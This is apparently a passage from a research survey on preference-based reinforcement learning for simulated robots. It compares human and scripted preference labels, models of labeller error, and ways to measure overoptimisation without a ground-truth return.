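Preference labels can improve a policy more when the recordings vary in quality. If half of the recorded episodes earn 4,000 and half earn 1,000, a cloned policy might start near 2,500 and could gain 1,500 by learning to imitate the better half. Taranovic and colleagues consider their recordings from four policies more realistic than recordings made by adding random noise to an expert's actions. But mixing also makes the reference policy more varied, and it made CPL perform worse in Cho and colleagues' experiments, so the experimenter should also test on recordings from a single policy. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert recordings, which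 mix two levels of skill, Li and colleagues found that policies performed worse as the training reward became less like the true one.

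## What changes when people give the labels

People compare segments using their own judgement rather than a formula, and they may want something that the simulator's reward function leaves out. Some researchers have still collected human labels for tasks that have a reward function, so they can score the resulting policies by gold return.

### Human and scripted labels on the same tasks

An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, tested DPPO with both kinds of label. DPPO uses distances between actions instead of log-probabilities. Let $d^+$ be the average distance between the policy's actions and the recorded actions in the preferred segment, and $d^-$ the same average for the rejected segment. DPPO minimises the average of

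$$\log\big(1 + e^{\,d^+ - \lambda d^-}\big)$$

Setting $\lambda$ below 1 discourages the policy from moving away from both segments, and CPL's bias term is an adaptation of the same idea.

The human datasets contain only 100 to 500 comparisons per task. DPPO therefore trains a classifier to predict which of two whole segments a person would prefer, then uses it to label pairs from a much larger set of recordings. It keeps only the predicted winner, so a prediction of 51% counts as much as one of 99%, and the labels used to train the policy no longer show how unsure the person was.

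With human labels, DPPO's normalised score averaged 78.8 on the D4RL running tasks. A baseline that combined a transformer reward model with an offline reinforcement-learning algorithm averaged 67.8 using IQL and 62.2 using CQL. When An and colleagues switched to scripted partial-return labels, DPPO and the IQL version performed about as well as before, but the CQL version got much worse. DPPO still scored highest, and the CQL version had already been last on average, so the switch changed the gaps between the methods more than their order. An and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't treat human and scripted labels as interchangeable.

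The CPL paper also tests its method on human labels, using the same kind of classifier to extend them. The table adds DPPO's scores on the same recordings. P-IQL and the transformer use reward models.

| Recordings | Human labels | P-IQL | Transformer | CPL | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 | 108.6 |
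| Hopper, medium-replay | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 | 50.9 |

CPL did very well on Hopper's medium-expert recordings and badly on Walker2d's medium-replay ones. CPL assumes that labels follow regret, and its developers suggest that the Walker2d labels may not. The researchers who collected the labels had told them that a single person gave the labels, following rules planned in advance.

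This is plausible, but DPPO scores within three points of CPL in every row, and its loss isn't derived from regret. The weakness may come from something the two methods share, such as the classifier or the contrastive loss. With scripted labels, Shan and colleagues' reverse-KL policy also lost 89% of its return on Walker2d's medium-replay recordings. The baseline is uncertain too, because when An and colleagues reran the transformer with IQL on the same recordings, it scored 43.3 instead of 76.6, with a standard deviation of 39.8 between seeds.

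Crowd-sourced labels gave similar results. *DPR* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a diffusion model to learn the reward from Uni-RLHF, a dataset that adds crowd-sourced and scripted labels to D4RL recordings. Over nine sets of running-robot recordings with crowd labels, the better version of this method averaged 79.3 with IQL, compared with 72.7 for an ordinary reward network. The paper reports that diffusion-based rewards also improved performance with scripted labels, so its main result held for both kinds.

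However, these scores vary so much between runs that they could hide a large effect of the labels. On Hopper's medium-replay recordings, a transformer reward model with IQL scored 22.7 in Uni-RLHF's results and 88.8 when Pang and colleagues reran it. On Hopper's medium recordings with a different algorithm, TD3BC, the score fell from 99.4 to 22.4.

The number of labels also made surprisingly little difference. With IQL, one version of Pang and colleagues' method averaged 64.8 with two labelled pairs and 78.8 with 2,000. This fits the audits of D4RL, where policies often did well with no useful reward. If two comparisons can produce most of the score, similar scores from human and scripted labels are weak evidence that the labels are similar.

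Shin and colleagues ran a small study on a maze task that had passed their audit. Six people each compared 100 pairs of segments to show where a ball should go. Training with a reward model learned from 15 of the pooled comparisons led to a return of 122.6, compared with 134.6 for training on the true reward. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and training on the true reward scores 100, the human labels scored 86.6 and the same number of scripted labels scored 86.4.

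The match is close, but the task makes it easy. Shin and colleagues asked the participants to teach a particular goal location, and the true reward depends only on the distance to the goal, so people had little room to want something different. The study also used a reward model, so it doesn't test whether a reward-free policy would respond the same way.

### What people seem to judge

The choice between partial-return and regret labels depends partly on which is closer to human judgement. Knox and colleagues tested this with workers recruited online, who learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep cost 50. Each move also cost a small amount that depended on the road surface and changed slightly with coins and roadblocks. The workers played several practice rounds, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives.

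Knox and colleagues removed participants who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Among pairs whose partial returns differed by a fixed amount, people's preferences also correlated with how much each drive had improved the van's position, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. Regret includes this improvement, but partial return does not.

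They then measured how well each formula predicted the answers on held-out data:

| Prediction | Average loss | Typical probability given to the person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts the loss into a geometric mean probability. Regret predicts people's preferences better than partial return does, but most of the uncertainty remains. Some of that uncertainty is unavoidable, because "no preference" answers count as half a vote for each drive and so can't have a loss below 0.69.

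The regret formula also did better when Knox and colleagues used the answers to learn a reward function. With about 18 to 90 preferences, it led to a near-optimal policy more often than the other formula. With at least 181 preferences, both formulas always led to one.

These results support regret labels as the better imitation of a person. A major limitation is that the workers knew the reward function, because the instructions had explained it in dollars. Someone who watches a robot arm may have only a rough idea of optimal behaviour and no idea how many points a movement is worth. Knox and colleagues also suspect that people's training and the labelling interface can influence whether they judge the decision or its outcome. Whether people prefer a risky move that happens to succeed could therefore depend on the instructions.

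### Scripted teachers with human faults

Lee and colleagues made their simulated labellers less perfect by adding one fault at a time. Write $S_1$ and $S_2$ for the partial returns of two segments of $H$ steps. The perfect teacher always prefers the larger one. The five imperfect teachers work as follows:

- **Random.** The teacher follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with $S_1$ and $S_2$ as scores and a rationality constant of 1. This imitates a person whose answers are inconsistent, especially when the segments are close.
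- **Short-sighted.** The teacher replaces each partial return with $\sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t$, with $\gamma = 0.9$. This imitates a person who remembers the end of a clip best.
- **Skipping.** The teacher gives no label if $\max(S_1, S_2) < \delta_{\text{skip}}$. This imitates a person who sees nothing worth choosing in either clip.
- **Undecided.** The teacher declares a tie if $|S_1 - S_2| < \delta_{\text{equal}}$. This imitates a person who finds the two clips equally good.
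- **Mistaken.** The teacher reverses its answer with probability $\epsilon = 0.1$. This imitates accidental errors, such as pressing the wrong key.

The random and mistaken teachers make different errors. The random teacher mislabels 12% of pairs whose segments differ by 2 points, but almost none that differ by 20 points. The mistaken teacher mislabels 10% of pairs in both cases, so some of its labels contradict the reward by a wide margin.

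The short-sighted teacher can consistently mislabel the same pair of segments. Suppose one 64-step segment earns 5 points per step for the first 54 steps and nothing afterwards, while another earns 5 points per step only during the last ten. Their partial returns are 270 and 50, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ the teacher scores them 17.4 and 32.6, so it reliably prefers the second segment.

Lee and colleagues tested two reward-model methods on four tasks, with ten runs each. Both methods worked fairly well with the perfect, skipping and undecided teachers, but often did poorly with the random and mistaken ones. On a four-legged walking robot, the skipping and undecided teachers gave better results than the perfect one. A perfect teacher picks a winner even when two segments are nearly the same or both are bad, and those labels may not be very useful.

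In *RoDiF*, Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026) studied the mistaken teacher's error, randomly reversed labels, in reward-free training. They started with diffusion policies that could already do a task in several ways and trained them to prefer one, such as passing obstacles on the left. They labelled the data without human raters, by pairing every recording of the preferred way with every recording of another way, and then reversed some of the labels at random.

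An ordinary DPO loss pulls hard on a label that the policy contradicts. If the gap $d$ for a comparison is −5, the slope of $\log(1 + e^{-d})$ has a size of 0.99, and it stays near 1 however wrong the label is. RoDiF instead treats each comparison as a vote, $\sigma(d) = 1/(1 + e^{-d})$. The loss is roughly

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(d_i) - (1 - q)N\Big)$$

where $q$ is the assumed share of wrong labels. At a gap of −5, a vote has a slope of only 0.007, so a label that strongly conflicts with the policy has little direct pull. Once the total comfortably exceeds the target, the whole loss becomes nearly flat and training slows down.

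Vatsa and colleagues measured task success separately from how often the policy behaved in the preferred way. The table shows both as percentages for the starting policy, the policy trained on clean labels, and the policy trained with 30% of labels reversed.

| Task and preference | Success: start, clean, 30% reversed | Preferred way: start, clean, 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles, pass on the left | 78, 88, 84 | 20, 88, 84 |
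| Push blocks, red to red | 58, 53, 54 | 20, 68, 66 |
| Sort blocks, red then blue | 82, 84, 84 | 23, 38, 33 |
| Align a box, push from inside | 5, 12, 8 | 82, 90, 86 |
| Stack blocks, red then blue then green | 23, 29, 27 | 26, 52, 41 |

Most of the change in behaviour persisted despite the wrong labels. With clean labels, a standard DPO loss did about as well as RoDiF, but it got worse as the share of reversed labels grew. However, Vatsa and colleagues set $q$ from the known error rate on the obstacle and pushing tasks, which a developer with real human labels couldn't do. On the other three tasks, they used 0.45 throughout, so the method doesn't always need an accurate estimate of the error rate.

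### What scripted labels leave out

Random errors are the easiest human fault to simulate, and probably the least worrying. If a labeller gets 10% of answers wrong at random, more labels on the same pair will eventually reveal the right answer. A systematic bias doesn't average out. If people consistently mistake fast movement for skill, increasing the number of labels from 1,000 to 10,000 will reproduce the same mistake more precisely.

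Of the five imperfect teachers, only the short-sighted one consistently ranks some segments in the wrong order. To test how bias affects overoptimisation, an experimenter could train on its labels, plot the usual gold return, and repeat the run with perfect labels. An earlier or lower peak with the short-sighted teacher would show the effect of that bias, though real raters may have other biases.

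A second omission is disagreement among labellers. Suppose that 60% of people prefer an arm that opens the drawer quickly and 40% prefer one that opens it gently. A Bradley-Terry model with a single score per segment would fit their pooled labels with a score gap of only 0.4, as if one person slightly preferred speed. More careful labelling wouldn't help, because nobody made an error. There would also be no single true return to plot, since each group would score the same policy differently.

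In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) compared five methods on crowd-sourced labels. None predicted held-out preferences well, which they attribute to differences between the annotators. Their own method assumes a single annotator. In Shin and colleagues' maze study, by contrast, pooling six people's answers gave better results than most individuals' answers did. Those six had the same goal, and pooling gave the algorithm 600 comparisons to choose from instead of 100. Whether pooling helps therefore depends on whether people are trying to teach the same thing.

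People also miss some differences that scripted labels capture. A scripted label uses the exact reward, so it can separate two segments that differ by a hundredth of a point. The rewards for the D4RL running robots include a small penalty for effort, which is hard to see in a video. An and colleagues found that without a smoothness penalty, their classifier could give very different predictions for two almost identical segments from the same recording. They point out that a person would probably not notice any difference between such segments. A policy trained on scripted labels may therefore learn details that it couldn't learn from human labels.

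People can also use criteria that are missing from the reward. They may dislike a jerky movement, a gripper that passes too close to someone's hand, or a walker that drags one leg. Adding noise to a scripted teacher can't reproduce these preferences, because the teacher still calculates its answers from the same reward.

### When the labeller wanted the return to fall

The gold return comes from a formula that the benchmark designer chose, so it can fall simply because a human labeller wanted something else.

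Suppose a person prefers a drawer that opens gently. Meta-World gives 10 points per step once the drawer is open, so opening it 60 steps later can lower the return by up to 600 points. As the policy learns to be gentle, the preference loss improves and the gold return falls. The curve would meet this report's definition of overoptimisation even though the policy was doing what the person asked for.

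Christiano and colleagues' backflip experiment is an extreme example of a mismatch between what people want and what the environment's standard reward measures. They had no suitable reward for a backflip, so they trained a simulated one-legged robot from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The robot's standard reward is for hopping forwards without falling over. Progress towards a good backflip could easily look like a collapse in performance if it were scored by that reward.

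Shin and colleagues created less dramatic examples. In one maze, the supervisor wanted the ball to avoid a region on its way to the goal. After 25 comparisons, the policy learned to take a longer route around it. The standard reward is higher for the short route through that region.

They also used a cart that can swing a pole, starting with recordings of random movements. For one preference, the policy spun the pole anticlockwise in 190 of 200 steps, up from 72 in the recordings. For another, it kept the pole balanced in 111 steps, up from 23. Under a reward for balancing, the first policy would count as a failure and the second as a success, although both had learned what the supervisor wanted.

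In Vatsa and colleagues' experiments, the task score and the preference are nearly independent. Passing an obstacle on the right is just as successful as passing it on the left, so the success rate could stay flat while the policy learned the preference, later forgot it, or learned the opposite. In the pushing task, success fell by five points while the preferred behaviour rose from 20% to 68%. Labellers would disagree about whether to accept that trade, and the success rate alone isn't enough to decide who is right.

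Sometimes it isn't clear whether the policy or the standard is at fault. On Hopper's medium-replay recordings with 200 human labels, An and colleagues found that the transformer with IQL learned to stand still. They reasonably call this a failure, since the task is to move forwards, but standing still also fits their own example of desirable behaviour in this task, which is keeping balance and not falling. A low gold return shows that the robot isn't moving, but it doesn't show whether the method failed to learn to move or the labels never favoured movement.

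### Would human labels cure the fault?

Defenders of scripted experiments can accept all of this and still argue that the results matter for human labels. If return falls when the scripted labels are perfect, rater error can't be the cause, so the fault must lie in the loss, the policy class, the optimiser or the coverage of the data. Human labels fix none of these, and they are usually scarcer. Defenders would therefore expect a method that fails with perfect scripted labels to fail with human labels too.

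The results on human labels give this argument some support. Shin and colleagues got almost the same return from human and scripted labels, and so did An and colleagues with two of their three methods. Some methods also failed clearly with clean scripted preferences. Vatsa and colleagues trained two other reward-free methods without any reversed labels, apparently on the obstacle task. Success fell from 78% at the start to 65% with IPO and 43% with SimPO, a variant of DPO with no reference policy. Ordinary human labelling errors would be unlikely to prevent these declines.

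Scripted labels, though error-free, aren't always the easiest to learn from. An and colleagues' CQL version did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones. Christiano and colleagues found that human labels worked clearly better than scripted ones on a four-legged robot, apparently because they had asked people to favour an upright posture, which made the task easier to learn. Noise can also help. If a method fails because error-free labels push its probabilities to extremes, a few contradictory answers might keep them more moderate.

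The true reward isn't always the best signal to train on. On a task in which a robotic hand manipulates a pen, DPPO averaged 75.7 with human labels, while IQL averaged 52.6 with the true reward. Pang and colleagues' learned rewards also beat the true reward on some Hopper recordings. The pen results vary widely between seeds, and a method that stays close to human demonstrations may have an advantage on that task, so this doesn't show that human labels are more accurate than the simulator's reward. Still, a less accurate signal can produce a higher gold return.

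The evidence that people and programs closely agree is also weaker than it appears, because these studies compare the returns of trained policies rather than the answers people and programs gave to the same pairs. Two sets of labels can disagree often and still lead to similar policies, particularly on recordings where almost any labels work.

Tests with scripted labels are therefore most useful for rejecting methods. If ground-truth return falls sharply in such a test, developers should take the result seriously unless they have a specific reason to expect human labels to help. A pass is much weaker evidence that a method will work with human labels, because the test doesn't include biases shared by raters, disagreement between them or criteria beyond the reward. The point at which return peaks probably transfers worst of all, since it depends on the number of labels, how noisy they are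 and the criteria used to give them.

### What can stand in for a gold return

The cheapest substitute for ground-truth returns is a set of human comparisons held out of training. The experimenter measures accuracy as how often the policy's implicit reward ranks the preferred segment higher. If accuracy rises on the training comparisons but falls on the held-out ones, the policy is overfitting.

The score is meaningful only when compared with the highest score a predictor could reach. Suppose two people independently label the same pairs and agree on 80% of them. If both make errors equally often and at random, each is right about 89% of the time, so even a perfect predictor would match only 89% of one person's labels. If groups of people really disagree, the maximum could be lower still. Without an estimate of this maximum, nobody can tell whether the poor predictions in Zhou and Biyik's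 crowd-label experiment come from a weak model or from labels that no single model could predict.

A more serious limitation of using held-out comparisons to measure overoptimisation is that they usually come from the same recordings as the training set, so they don't show what the new policy does. In Shan and colleagues' experiments, the diffusion policies whose returns collapsed might still have ranked held-out segments well.

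People who didn't give the training labels can judge the new behaviour directly. The experimenter runs the reference policy and several checkpoints from the same starting positions and shows these raters pairs of episodes. If they prefer a middle checkpoint to the final one, even though the preference loss kept improving, that is the closest human equivalent of a falling gold return. Whole episodes are better than short clips because a policy may have learned to look good for 64 steps at a time.

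Comparing policies by human judgement takes many answers. A win rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points with 100 comparisons between two policies, and 2.5 points with 400. Comparing 20 checkpoints with the reference policy at 400 judgements each would take 8,000 answers, far more than the 100 to 500 labels that trained many of these policies. Comparing each pair among the starting, middle and final policies would take only 1,200, which can show that quality fell but only roughly when.

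New raters also remove only some errors. They don't share one person's private rules, such as those behind the Walker2d labels, but they may share a bias towards behaviour that looks impressive on video. The experimenter should give them the same task description the original labellers had, because instructions also affect the labels.

Task success takes less work to measure and is less subjective if a sensor or program can check it. Measuring it shows whether a policy can still open the drawer after learning to be gentle, but not whether the policy is gentle. Vatsa and colleagues therefore report success and the preferred behaviour as two separate scores, and Shin and colleagues similarly count the steps in which the pole spins or balances. This works whenever the experimenter can state the preference precisely enough to write a test for it after training. For the backflip, a program could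 count full rotations and upright landings, although it wouldn't measure how graceful they were.

A simulator with a known reward can show how far to trust these substitutes. An experimenter could train on scripted labels, calculate held-out accuracy and success rate at every checkpoint, and use a separate scripted teacher as the fresh rater. If the rater's preferred checkpoint is close to the peak in gold return, the same procedure is more likely to work with people. The test would be harder and more realistic if this teacher had a different fault from the teacher that labelled the training data.
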